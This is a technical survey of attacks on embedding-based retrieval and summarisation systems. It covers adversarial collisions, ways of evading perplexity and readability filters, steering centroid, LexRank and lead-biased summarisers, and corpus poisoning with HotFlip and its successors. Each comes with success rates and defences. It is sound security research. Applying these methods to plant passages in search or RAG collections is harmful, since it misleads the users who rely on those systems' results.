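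Chang and colleagues also reduced the need for transfer. Their search keeps a probability for every word at every position, much as the 2020 method does, but it doesn't need gradients. In each round, it draws 5,000 random ten-token triggers, gets their vectors from the model's provider, and raises the probabilities of the words in the best fifth. Thirty rounds take 150,000 requests and cost $0.21 per target query with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. An attacker can therefore optimise directly against a commercial embedding model without its weights, but must still find out or guess which model the system uses.

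### What a perplexity filter costs

Song and colleagues tested the obvious defence, filtering texts by their perplexity under GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They set the filter to remove 90% of the collisions and measured its false-positive rate, the share of genuine texts it wrongly removed.

| Task | Unconstrained | Padded | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases, news sentences | 0.0% | 47.5% | 94.9% |
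| Paraphrases, Quora questions | 0.0% | 15.8% | 20.5% |
| Document retrieval | 0.8% | 29.3% | 13.7% |
| Choosing a reply, Persona-Chat | 5.2% | 76.5% | 93.8% |
| Summarisation | 3.1% | 52.8% | 59.8% |

Unconstrained collisions are easy to filter out without losing much real text. For the other two kinds, the filter removes a large share of the real text and still misses a tenth of the collisions. At a false-positive rate of 52.8%, a thirty-sentence article would lose about 16 of its own sentences before reaching the summariser.

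In the summarisation task, an attacker who only has to get past software can use padded collisions, which were nearly as hard to filter as natural ones. They ranked first in 90.7% of articles, a loss of about 9 percentage points. Trying to satisfy a human reader as well lowers the success rate much more, since natural collisions ranked first in only 30.4% of articles.

Padding is less useful against a filter that checks more than perplexity. In *Adversarial Decoding*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024) built a filter by asking GPT-4o to rate how readable each text was. They tested it on planted passages from BEAST, an earlier method whose output has low perplexity but reads as gibberish. When set to remove 80% of those passages, the readability filter removed none of the clean passages, whereas a perplexity filter removed 13.3% of the clean passages. The readability filter would probably also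 remove padded collisions, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Zhang and colleagues then built an attack that raises readability and similarity together, much as natural collisions do, but uses a newer language model to propose the words. When the readability filter removed 80% of these passages, it also removed 63.3% of clean ones. In a separate check, three student volunteers gave texts near the attack's target readability an average rating of 3.9 out of 5, while GPT-4o gave them 2.1. Even GPT-4o's lower ratings did not separate planted passages from ordinary web text. The passages still transferred poorly between embedding models.

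Perplexity filters have become easier to evade. Chang and colleagues found that repeating the planted text lowered its perplexity below that of clean documents without weakening the attack. This repetition exploits the same quirk as the padding of 2020. Attackers can also have a language model write the whole passage. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), a perplexity detector achieved an AUROC of 0.548 on planted passages for Natural Questions. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random planted passage as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. On financial questions, the planted passages were more fluent than the genuine ones, and a filter for high perplexity missed them all.

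Human readers are harder to fool than a perplexity filter, but they still miss most of the newer passages. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), ten annotators with experience in language research reviewed 600 documents, a quarter of them genuine. They flagged 83.3% of passages from an earlier HotFlip attack and 56.7% of those from Zou and colleagues' method, but only 14.7% of those written to stay fluent. They rated the fluency of this last group slightly below that of genuine documents, at 4.03 against 4.52.

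## Steering which sentences a summariser selects

Song and colleagues needed a model's weights to get collisions into the summaries of PreSumm, which scores sentences with a trained network. Other extractive summarisers use simpler rules, and an attacker can tell from the rules alone which sentences they favour. Some rank a sentence by how close its embedding is to the document's average vector, and others by how many other sentences it resembles. Many summarisers, including trained ones, also favour sentences that appear early in the document.

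Researchers seem to have published few attacks, if any, on summarisers that rank sentences by averages or resemblance, so the argument that these rules can be manipulated rests mostly on their formulas. More experimental evidence supports the preference for early sentences, but it comes mainly from summarisers that write new text.

### Closeness to the average

A centroid summariser adds up the vectors of all the sentences and ranks each sentence by its cosine similarity to the total, called the centroid:

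$$\text{score}(s_i) = \cos(s_i, c), \qquad c = s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n$$

Dividing the total by n would give the true average but wouldn't change the ranking, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on vector length. Early versions built the vectors with TF-IDF. *Mining both Commonality and Specificity from Multiple Documents for Multi-Document Summarization* (2023) describes later versions that use embeddings.

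In this constructed example, an article has three sentences with the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), which add up to (2.4, 1.4). An attacker wants the summariser to pick an off-topic sentence with the vector (0, 1). The table gives each sentence's similarity to the centroid.

| What the attacker adds | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | Planted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.864 | 0.993 | 0.921 | – |
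| One copy of (0, 1) | 0.707 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.707 |
| Five copies of (0, 1) | 0.351 | 0.843 | 0.960 | 0.936 |
| Six copies of (0, 1) | 0.309 | 0.818 | 0.946 | 0.951 |
| One sentence along the centroid | 0.864 | 0.993 | 0.921 | 1.000 |

Without an attack, the summariser selects the second sentence. It does not select an off-topic sentence that appears only once, but each copy moves the centroid closer to that sentence, and with six copies the summariser selects it. An article with ten times as many sentences in the same proportions would need 59 copies.

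The attacker can instead write one sentence whose vector points along the centroid, about (0.86, 0.50). This sentence ranks first however long the article is, because adding it doesn't change the centroid's direction and no sentence can score above 1. Fitting a message into it is difficult, since off-topic words move the vector away from the centroid. To beat 0.993, the sentence has to stay within about 7 degrees of the centroid. If the summariser prints three sentences, the planted sentence can be further away, because it only has to beat the third-best genuine one.

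In *LexRank*, Erkan and Radev (2011) describe another weakness, which affects the TF-IDF version. This version scores a sentence by adding up the weights of its words, so a sentence full of rare words can score highly even if none of them occurs anywhere else in the documents.

### The penalty for repetition

A summariser that scores sentences one at a time may repeat a fact, so many systems add a rule against repetition. *Revisiting the Centroid-based Method* (Gholipour Ghalandari, 2017) tested a rule that skips any sentence whose similarity to one already chosen is above 0.6. The test used 50 groups of ten news articles and measured ROUGE-1, the share of words in human-written summaries that also appear in the program's summary. Without the rule, the score fell from 37.9% to 35.5%.

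Maximal marginal relevance, which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed in 1998, subtracts a penalty instead. At each step the summariser picks the sentence s with the highest value of

$$\lambda \cos(s, c) - (1-\lambda)\max_{t \in T} \cos(s, t)$$

where T is the set of sentences already chosen and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance counts against repetition.

The two rules only keep the summariser from printing a second copy, so they don't stop the attack. The summariser computes the centroid before choosing any sentences, so the six copies have already moved the centroid, and the first sentence chosen has no penalty. To stop the attack, the summariser has to remove duplicates before computing the centroid, which leaves one off-topic sentence with a score of 0.707.

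The redundancy penalty does not stop the summariser from selecting the single sentence aligned with the centroid, and it can even help the attack. Once that sentence is selected, every other sentence is exactly as similar to it as to the centroid, so its score becomes (2λ − 1) cos(s, c). If λ is below 0.5, this reverses the order of the remaining sentences, so with λ = 0.4 the sentence that would have ranked first without the attack comes last.

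Gholipour Ghalandari also tried scoring whole summaries by comparing the sum of the chosen sentences with the centroid. This made the rule against repetition almost unnecessary, since ROUGE-1 was about 38.6% with or without the rule. But the program builds the summary one sentence at a time, starting with the sentence closest to the centroid, so it would still choose the planted sentence first.

### Links between sentences

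Graph-based summarisers compare every pair of sentences and link those whose similarity is above a threshold. The simplest version, degree centrality, ranks a sentence by its number of links, including one to itself. Erkan and Radev describe each link as a vote and warn that "several unwanted sentences" can "vote for each other". Their method, LexRank, therefore gives more weight to votes from sentences that are themselves important:

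$$p(u) = \frac{d}{N} + (1-d)\sum_{v \in \text{adj}(u)} \frac{p(v)}{\deg(v)}$$

Here p(u) is the importance of sentence u, N is the number of sentences, adj(u) is the set of sentences linked to u, and deg(v) is the number of links v has. The constant d, usually between 0.1 and 0.2, gives every sentence a small minimum score. Google's original PageRank formula ranked web pages the same way. TextRank, which Rada Mihalcea and Paul Tarau published in 2004, applies a similar method to single documents.

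The formula protects against an attacker who simply adds many copies of an unrelated sentence. Erkan and Radev give an example with eleven sentences from news reports about Iraq, in which the most central sentence has nine links at a threshold of 0.1. Suppose an attacker adds ten copies of a sentence unrelated to all eleven. Each copy has ten links, so the copies rank first under degree centrality. Under LexRank, the copies only pass importance among themselves, and each scores exactly 1/N, the average for all 21 sentences. Adding more copies still leaves each one at the average. The central news sentence keeps a score about 1.5 times the average, so it still ranks first.

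A single well-worded sentence can top LexRank's ranking without any copies. If a planted sentence is linked to every other sentence, the sum that determines its score includes every term in any other sentence's sum, so no other sentence can outrank it. These links may be easy to get because, at a threshold of 0.1, a similarity of 0.11 counts as much as one of 0.90. Erkan and Radev found that this low threshold produced the best summaries. They also tested a version that weights each link by its similarity, which would make weak links less useful to an attacker.

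### Flooding a summary of many documents

Copies are easier to plant when a program summarises many documents, such as news reports or product reviews. Six identical sentences would look odd in one article but not across six websites, since news agencies sell their reports to many outlets. An attacker can also paraphrase each copy to get past a filter for exact duplicates. A filter that compares vectors could catch the paraphrases, but it would also remove genuine reports of the same event, and these summarisers use repetition across sources to identify what is important.

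The closest experiment to flooding is a test of accidental noise, in which Erkan and Radev added two unrelated documents to each group of ten and compared the resulting summaries with human ones. On the main 2004 dataset, average ROUGE-1 fell from 36.7% to 36.3% for the centroid method and from 37.4% to 36.6% for LexRank. These small drops are reassuring about random documents, but nobody had written the added documents to get their sentences selected, and there was no reason to expect them to resemble each other. ROUGE-1 also doesn't measure how often unrelated sentences got into the summaries.

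In *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025) propose judging sources by their agreement on facts instead of by similarity. To judge one source, a language model drafts a summary from all the others and splits it into claims. It then records whether each source supports, contradicts or ignores each claim. A source gains points when it agrees with another source on the same claim, and loses points when its position on one claim matches the other source's position on a different claim. The subtraction removes the advantage of supporting every claim. The final summary excludes sources that score below a threshold.

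Jiang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, honest reporting earns the highest expected score. They assume that different authors write the pages separately, so that two pages agree on a claim only because of what is true. They also assume that the other sources are informative on average. Their example has three sources that warn of a storm in Paris and two that promote an outdoor amusement park. If the park's owner planted ten more pages, the proof wouldn't apply, because most of the claims would come from the owner and most of the sources would agree with them.

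### Early sentences

Some summarisers give a sentence extra points for its position. MEAD, the toolkit in which Erkan and Radev ran their tests, gives a document's first sentence a position score of 1 and its last a score of 0. *Centrality-as-Relevance* (2014) describes an early version of MEAD that also rewarded sentences resembling the first one. Whoever writes the opening sentence could therefore also raise the scores of sentences similar to it.

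Journalists put the main facts first, so a sentence's position in a news article is a good guide to its importance. When Erkan and Radev ranked sentences by position alone, ROUGE-1 was 36.9%, within a point of both the centroid method and LexRank. A model trained on news can also learn to favour early sentences, a shortcut called lead bias.

Thota and Nilizadeh (2024), in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, used lead bias to get sentences left out of summaries. Their hypothetical attacker spreads a false story and wants to keep it out of the summaries that fact-checkers read, so that nobody debunks it. The attacker doesn't have the model's weights, and either changes only the first few sentences of the first document or moves that document.

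They tried eleven changes:

- inserting, deleting or swapping letters, or replacing them with look-alike characters from another alphabet
- deleting a word, or replacing it with a synonym or a look-alike spelling
- moving a sentence to the end of its document, paraphrasing it, or rewriting it in look-alike characters
- moving the first document to the end

For the letter and word changes, the attacker picks important words that also appear in the original summary, so they need to see that summary first.

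Thota and Nilizadeh tested three trained summarisers and three chatbots on groups of news articles (Multi-News) and scientific abstracts (Multi-XScience). The table shows how often the targeted opening sentences appeared in the Multi-News summaries.

| Model | No change | Letters deleted | Sentence paraphrased | Look-alike words | Sentence moved to end | Document moved to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
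| BART-Large | 87.4% | 17.4% | 13.8% | 16.3% | 20.2% | 10.9% |
| T5-Small | 82.6% | 20.5% | 26.6% | 17.7% | 15.4% | 9.2% |
| Pegasus-Large | 82.7% | 24.4% | 24.5% | 18.2% | 12.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.7% | 92.1% | 83.5% | 36.6% | 28.7% | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 91.5% | 91.5% | 87.9% | 64.7% | 34.6% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 94.9% | 92.9% | 75.8% | 32.9% | 16.4% | 11.9% |

All six models are abstractive, meaning they write summaries in their own words. This makes it hard to measure whether a source sentence "appeared in the summary", and Thota and Nilizadeh don't explain how their program matched source sentences with rewritten ones. If it searched for the altered wording, it would have counted a sentence as left out when a model had only corrected its spelling. The fall from 87.4% to 17.4% after a few letters were deleted is therefore hard to interpret.

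The results for moved text are more convincing because its wording stays the same. They are also the most likely to carry over to an extractive summariser, if its scorer has learned to favour early sentences. The effect of misspellings and look-alike characters may not carry over, since it would depend on how far they shift a sentence's vector.

The "no change" column shows that opening sentences reached the summary 83% to 95% of the time without any optimisation, which is the most relevant result for an attacker who wants a sentence included. However, these were the documents' original openings and were usually worth including. Thota and Nilizadeh didn't test an unrelated sentence in the same place.

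A summary can mislead readers by leaving things out, even if every sentence in it is genuine. *"TL;DR:" Out-of-Context Adversarial Text Summarization and Hashtag Recommendation* (2021) describes a summariser built to select the sentences that support one side of an article. The attacker runs the summariser, so they don't need to change the article's text.

Thota and Nilizadeh's second attack changes the training data, so it needs far more access than planting a sentence. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's predictions, to find the examples most worth altering. They trained each of the three summarisers on 2,000 examples and replaced between 50 and 1,000 of the summaries with versions that reversed the sentiment or added abuse. With sentiment-reversed summaries, altering 5% of the data had a slight effect, and 30% strongly skewed all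 three models. Once 7.5% of the examples were altered, BART also began copying sentences from the source instead of rewriting them.

Other attacks on abstractive summarisers also begin by finding the most influential text. Li (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Generative Models*, deletes one sentence at a time, measures how much the summary's ROUGE score falls, and paraphrases up to five sentences per document whose deletion lowers the score most. This is close to Samadi and colleagues' word-deletion test for job descriptions. *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation* (2023) does something similar with single words. These attacks aim to make the summary worse, not to insert a chosen message.

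### When a language model chooses

Language models now do much of the sentence selection, and a sentence's position can affect their choices too. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) asked models to extract evidence from long documents and then summarise it. All the base models neglected the middle of the documents, although in most of the datasets the content of the reference summaries came evenly from the whole document. Training on documents with shuffled parts could reduce this bias, but it also lowered the quality of the evidence and citations.

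The effect of article order on a whole summary may be small. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 40 sets of three news articles about abortion. Each set contained one supportive, one neutral and one opposed article, and was presented in all six possible orders. The summaries were closer to whichever article came first, as measured by BERTScore, but position explained only 4% to 7% of the variation. Two other measures, one of shared wording and one of factual consistency, showed no significant effect.

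Newer models may have almost no position bias. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested models of many sizes on multiple-choice and multi-document tasks in five languages. Position still mattered for small models and in languages other than English, but models that reason at length before answering were "nearly immune". The chatbots that Thota and Nilizadeh tested in 2024 are therefore a poor guide to current reasoning models, though a cheap summariser may still run on a small model.

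An attacker can also change the wording of a text. *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (2026) trained a model to rewrite search snippets, the short extracts shown with search results, to make a language model more likely to cite them in an overview. The trained model could also get a snippet cited after the researchers had added irrelevant or harmful text to it. Changing the result's title failed because the overview model gave some weight to titles and left that result out. The researchers ran at least some of these attacks on the same overview system that had supplied the training signal, so the attacks might work less well on a different system.

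## Poisoning a search collection with a few passages

An attacker who adds a passage to a search collection has to outrank millions of genuine passages and usually can't predict what people will ask, whereas one who plants a sentence in a single article knows what it has to resemble. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, tested whether a few planted passages could reach the top results for queries the attacker had never seen. On the weakest retriever, a single passage reached the top results for most queries.

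### One passage per group of queries

The attacker in this study has the retriever's weights and a sample of real queries. The retriever scores passages by dot product, so the attacker looks for the passage a with the highest average score over a set of sample queries Q:

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} E_q(q) \cdot E_p(a)$$

The model E_q embeds queries, and E_p embeds passages. One text can't easily be close to questions on every subject, so the attacker first sorts the sample queries into groups with k-means. This method places k centres among the query vectors, assigns each query to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats these last two steps. To plant 50 passages, the attacker makes 50 groups and builds one passage for each.

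Each passage starts as a random passage from the collection and has 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). The attacker then improves it with HotFlip, which changes one token at a time, for 5,000 steps. Each step has four parts:

1. Pick one of the 50 positions at random, and a batch of 64 queries from the group.
2. Use the gradient to estimate how the average score would change if each token in the vocabulary stood in that position.
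3. Put each of the 100 tokens with the best estimates into the passage in turn, and compute the real score.
4. Keep the best of the 100 if it beats the current passage.

The estimate in the second part is a first-order approximation. If e_t is the vector of the current token, e_t′ the vector of a candidate and S the average score, then

$$S(a_{t \to t'}) - S(a) \approx (e_{t'} - e_t) \cdot \nabla_{e_t} S(a)$$

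The gradient ∇ describes how fast the score changes with each number in the current token's vector. Since e_t · ∇ is the same for every candidate, the attacker can rank candidates by e_t′ · ∇ alone. One matrix multiplication gives this dot product for all roughly 30,000 tokens in BERT's vocabulary.

The attacker has to rescore the best candidates because the linear approximation is reliable only near the current token's vector, and a replacement token's vector may be far away. Suppose, for example, that each token's vector is a single number x and the score is x − x². The current token has x = 0, where the score is 0 and the slope is 1. For a candidate with x = 0.4, the estimated gain is 0.4 and the real gain is 0.24. For a candidate with x = 1.5, the estimated gain is 1.5, but the score falls by 0.75. Without rescoring, the attacker would choose the second candidate and lower the passage's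 score.

The gradient estimate also misranks swaps on real retrievers. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) found that the gradient ranked the best swap first only 9% of the time, and in the top ten 58% of the time. Rescoring 100 candidates recovers many of the misranked swaps and takes about a three-hundredth of the computation needed to try all 30,000.

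### Success rates on unseen queries

Zhong and colleagues built passages from the 132,803 training queries of Natural Questions and added them to the dataset's collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. They then searched the collection with 3,452 other queries. Two years later, Li and colleagues reran the code. The table gives the retrieval success rates for the top 20 results.

| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages | 50 passages, 2025 rerun |
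|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Contriever-MS | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% | 96.0% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 7.0% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% | 24.4% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% | 34.5% |

Contriever learned from raw text, without questions paired with answers. The other four retrievers are supervised, meaning they learned from such pairs. Contriever-MS is Contriever with further training on MS MARCO, a set of web search queries, and DPR is Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever. The supervised retrievers were harder to attack, but when Zhong and colleagues planted 500 passages, under 0.02% of the collection, every retriever returned at least one of them for at least half of the test queries.

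The rerun broadly confirmed these results, but DPR trained on Natural Questions did better than the original paper reports. Li and colleagues didn't repeat the test with 500 passages, so the claim that every retriever fails on half the queries is least certain for this DPR model.

In the rerun, a single passage succeeded against Contriever-MS on 48.4% of queries, compared with 0.5% in the original. Li and colleagues suspect a typing error in the original figure, but got no reply when they wrote to ask. A single typing error can't be the whole explanation, because the rerun gave higher success rates for this retriever in all six settings. On MS MARCO with 50 passages, the rate was 95.3%, compared with 34.9% in the original.

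The MS MARCO figures also seem to come from very few queries. Li and colleagues list 6,980 test queries, but all five single-run results (4.7%, 11.6%, 25.6%, 95.3% and 97.7%) are multiples of 1/43. If the test used 43 queries, each one changes the success rate by 2.3 percentage points.

Zhong and colleagues also attacked two other kinds of search system, ColBERT and BM25. ColBERT keeps a separate vector for each token of a text, so changing one token affects the text's score less. Fifty planted passages of the usual length succeeded on 11.5% of queries, and passages five times as long succeeded on 20.1%. With BM25, which matches keywords, neither the passages built for Contriever nor those optimised for BM25 itself ever reached the top 20. The passages optimised for BM25 came out as one word, such as "what", repeated 50 times.

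The passages built for Contriever also worked in collections on other subjects. Zhong and colleagues added the 50 passages from Natural Questions, unchanged, to eight other collections. The passages reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions about finance, 97.2% of Quora questions and 90.0% of queries about COVID research. The lowest rate was 69.6%, in a collection of 8,674 debating arguments. The 50 passages made up 0.6% of that collection, a much larger share than in Wikipedia.

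### Winning with a long vector

Oddly, passages built for questions about basketball or plant biology can rank highly for questions about finance. Zhong and colleagues checked whether this was because the queries used to build the passages overlapped with the test queries. For each test query, they planted only the passage built for the most similar group of sample queries. On Natural Questions, the success rate stayed almost the same, at 94.2%. On a collection of scientific papers, it fell from 76.1% to 28.6%, so many of the successes there had come from passages built for unrelated queries.

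The likely reason is vector length. The dot product grows with length, so a very long vector can score highly for queries in many directions. Li and colleagues measured vector lengths in an attack that used no queries. They grouped the collection's passages and aimed each planted passage at the centre of a group. Against Contriever, the planted vectors had a length of 8.51 and the genuine ones 1.69. At those lengths, a planted passage with a cosine of only 0.2 to the query outscores a genuine passage with a cosine of 1, since 8.51 × 0.2 = 1.70.

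At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, or about six passages in the finance collection, this attack succeeded on more than 80% of queries against both versions of Contriever. It had little effect on DPR or on Dragon+, a stronger supervised retriever. Planted vectors for Dragon+ were only 8% longer than genuine ones, so they had to point in nearly the same direction as the query's vector to outrank genuine passages.

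The system's owner can counter an attack that relies on long vectors by limiting their length. When Zhong and colleagues capped every passage vector at a length of 1.75, the success rate of 50 adversarial passages against Contriever fell from 99.4% to 0.6%. The cap also lowered the share of ordinary queries with a correct passage in the top 20 from 56.7% to 53.4%. Switching to cosine similarity, which ignores length, stopped the attack but reduced that share to 49.8%. Zhong and colleagues warn that the cap may not help against passages aimed at a narrower set of queries, because those passages can rely more on the direction of their vectors.

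### Cheaper and stronger searches

The original attack was slow. Li and colleagues needed about four hours on one graphics processor for each 50-token passage, so 50 passages took 200 hours. They cut this to 15 minutes per passage by using a simple property of the dot product:

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} E_q(q) \cdot E_p(a) = \bar{q} \cdot E_p(a)$$

Here q̄ is the average of the query vectors. The attacker can compute it once and then compare each candidate with one vector instead of 64. Producing fifty passages now takes about 12.5 hours.

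The faster version worked about as well. On Natural Questions, 50 passages succeeded on 43.4% of queries against ANCE, compared with 34.5% in the rerun of the original code. Results with a single passage were less stable. Against Contriever, the success rate averaged 73.1%, with a standard deviation of 20 points across five random starts.

Su and colleagues made a different improvement, approximate greedy gradient descent, which considers swaps at every position in each step. HotFlip tries many tokens at one random position, so it can waste steps on a position where no swap helps, and even return to it. For a 30-token passage, the new method tries the five swaps with the best estimates at each position, or 150 candidates in total, the same number HotFlip was allowed at its one position. If none of them raises the score, the next step tries the next five at each position. In a comparison on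 Contriever, the new method's set included the best candidate more than 85% of the time, and HotFlip's less than 13%.

Better candidates helped most against ANCE, where a single passage succeeded on 80.9% of Natural Questions queries, compared with 65.7% for HotFlip. The gain was small on Contriever (92.5% vs. 91.1%) and negligible on DPR trained on Natural Questions (2.2% vs. 2.0%). Contriever is so easy to attack that swapping tokens at random, without using gradients, reached 80.2%.

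These rates are much higher than the earlier ones, mainly because the test was easier for the attacker. Su and colleagues searched 10,000 sampled passages rather than the full collection of 2.7 million. HotFlip's single passage succeeded on 65.7% of queries against ANCE in this small collection, but on only 1.0% in the full one. The comparison between the two methods is fair, but the rates are a poor guide to how either would perform against a real search system. It is also hard to explain why planting ten passages on Natural Questions hardly raised the rates above those for one, when in Zhong and colleagues' tests they rose steeply.

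### Searching among vectors instead of words

Both methods choose words one at a time, although the retriever ranks each passage by the vector of the whole passage. Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and Kanoulas (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, changed the vectors directly and then converted them back into words.

They first trained a model to recover a text from the vectors that the retriever computes for its tokens. On Wikipedia passages, it recovered about 99% of the tokens. The attacker then picks a genuine document that probably ranks highly for something, without knowing for what, and trains a small network to shift its token vectors. The network minimises

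$$L = L_{\text{MSE}} - \min(L_{\text{CE}}, 5)$$

L_MSE is the squared distance between the old and new vectors, so keeping it small should keep the document's rank. L_CE measures how far the recovered words differ from the original ones. The cap of 5 prevents training from making the words ever more different at the expense of vector similarity. The result is a nonsensical text with a vector similar to the document's but few of the same words.

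Against SimLM, a supervised retriever, each double took about two minutes to make, while the accelerated HotFlip took roughly four times as long on average. The doubles were also much closer to ordinary language as measured by a perplexity filter. Their perplexities ranged from 159 to 522 across six datasets, while HotFlip's ranged from about 6,000 to 59,000.

Li, Lupart and colleagues describe the two attacks as comparably effective, but HotFlip put more passages in the top ten on all six datasets. On Natural Questions, it succeeded for 77.3% of rankings, against 49.0% for the new method. The new method did better on four of the six datasets by the paper's main measure, but that measure is lenient because it counts a success whenever the planted document outranks the lowest-ranked relevant document. In one dataset, where each query has 95 relevant documents on average, even random noise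 succeeded 73.5% of the time. The new attack is faster and harder to filter, but probably somewhat weaker than HotFlip.

### Retrievers built on large language models

All of these attacks targeted fairly small models, but many current retrievers are large language models with billions of parameters, adapted to produce embeddings. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, ran the accelerated HotFlip on six of these larger retrievers and on two smaller models. The table shows how often at least one of 50 planted passages reached the top 20 when the attacker had full access to the model, averaged over five runs.

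| Retriever | Parameters | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever-MS | 110 million | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 561 million | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| DIVER | 4 billion | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Linq | 7 billion | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 8 billion | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 8 billion | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
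| GTE | 7 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The large models clearly did better than Contriever-MS, but model size isn't the only difference. Contriever-MS is the only one of the eight that uses the dot product, so it is the only one an attacker can exploit with long vectors. BGE-M3 is a fairer comparison because it is small but uses cosine similarity. The large models' advantage over BGE-M3 is much smaller and less consistent. DIVER did about as badly as BGE-M3 on Natural Questions and slightly worse on MS MARCO.

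Larger models within one family do seem to resist the attack better. On HotpotQA, its success rate fell from 25.1% for the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) to 11.0% for the largest (8 billion). On Natural Questions, however, the 4-billion model did slightly better than the largest.

No one has explained GTE's perfect score. Unlike in most language models, each token's representation in GTE depends on the tokens after it as well as those before it. Li and colleagues modified a small Qwen3 model to work the same way and found no consistent gain in robustness, though they retrained it on much less data than such a change may need. GTE's developers haven't published the details of its training. The score of 0.0% shows only that this search found no passage that works, and a better search might find one.

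### Attacking without the weights

Passages made with HotFlip rarely work on a model other than the one they were made for. Zhong and colleagues found success rates below 0.5% between similar models and no successes between different families, and the 2025 rerun had consistent results. In the 2026 study, the success rate was below 1% for every pairing of different models among the eight, even when the target was Contriever-MS. The only apparent exception is in Su and colleagues' appendix, where HotFlip passages made on one DPR model succeeded 38.4% of the time on the other. That test must have been far easier than their main one, because HotFlip's success rate against DPR trained on Natural Questions was 87.7% in the appendix test and 2.0% in the main test.

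Li, Lupart and colleagues found that their doubles transferred better than HotFlip's passages on most datasets, again by the lenient measure. They suggest that text closer to natural language is more likely to work on an unfamiliar model.

*VerTox* (2026) describes a language model trained by trial and error. The model was rewarded for writing documents that distort a ranking and contain false facts, and penalised for repeating the query. The resulting documents were fluent, and those written to attack one dense retriever also worked against other dense models, learned keyword models, rerankers and commercial embedding services. The failure of HotFlip passages to transfer is therefore poor evidence that keeping a model's weights secret protects a system.

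Chang and colleagues optimised their triggers directly against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. *TROPT* (2026) reports an attack on the same model with ten planted passages. This attack changes tokens at random and keeps the changes that raise the score, so it needs no gradient. Its success rate and that of a gradient-based attack on an open model were both between 72% and 76%.

### Nonsense in the results

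Most passages made for broad poisoning are meaningless. The one for the basketball questions includes "bulls" and "russell", the names of a team and a player, among dozens of unconnected words. A person who opens it may conclude only that the search engine is broken. Attackers could use such passages to make a search service worse, but not to spread false claims.

The damage also depends on how high the passages rank. An attack usually counts as successful if just one planted passage reaches the top 20, so the other 19 results may be genuine. In Su and colleagues' small collection, a single passage made with HotFlip ranked first for 83.8% of queries with Contriever, but for only 8.7% with ANCE. A question-answering system that reads five passages might lose one useful source, or none. In Zou and colleagues' tests, the system rarely gave the attacker's chosen answer even when meaningless text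 filled almost all five places.

Zhong and colleagues also tried to include a message by fixing a conspiracy slogan at the start of each passage and letting HotFlip change only the tokens after it. Against Contriever on Natural Questions, the success rate fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage, and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten. They conclude that users would see the slogan after two or three queries. This estimate is about right for ten passages if users read all 20 results, but with one passage it would take eight or nine queries on average. They tested this only on Contriever, the easiest of their retrievers to attack.

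## Poisoning a whole topic, and why some embedding models resist better

An attacker with a message to spread often needs to reach only the people who ask about one topic. Ben-Tov and Sharif designed the GASLITE attack for this case. Each planted passage starts with a fixed, readable message, followed by a 100-token trigger optimised against sample queries on the topic. With ten passages per topic, the attack's success rate ranged from 27% to 100% across nine embedding models.

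### From many queries to one point

The attacker wants to reach the top k for as many queries as possible. For a sample of queries Q and one planted passage with the vector p, the share of queries won is

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}\{\,q \cdot p > \varepsilon_q\,\}$$

Here ε_q is the score of the genuine passage in kth place, and the bracket equals 1 if the planted passage scores higher and 0 if not. The attacker can't maximise this share directly, because calculating ε_q requires access to the collection and a count that jumps from 0 to 1 gives no useful gradient. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore maximise the average score. As in the faster version of HotFlip, this equals q̄ · p, the passage's dot product with the average query vector q̄.

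For example, a passage with the vector (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 for the query (0.6, 0.8) and 0.80 for the query (1, 0), an average of 0.88. The average of the two queries is (0.8, 0.4), and its dot product with the passage is also 0.64 + 0.24 = 0.88. The attacker therefore needs only one text whose vector is near the average query, however many queries the sample contains.

The formula also shows why a narrow topic is easier to attack. If p has length 1, its average score is highest when it points in the same direction as q̄, and that score equals the length of q̄. This length is 0.89 for the two queries above, but it would be 1 for two identical queries and 0.71 for two at right angles.

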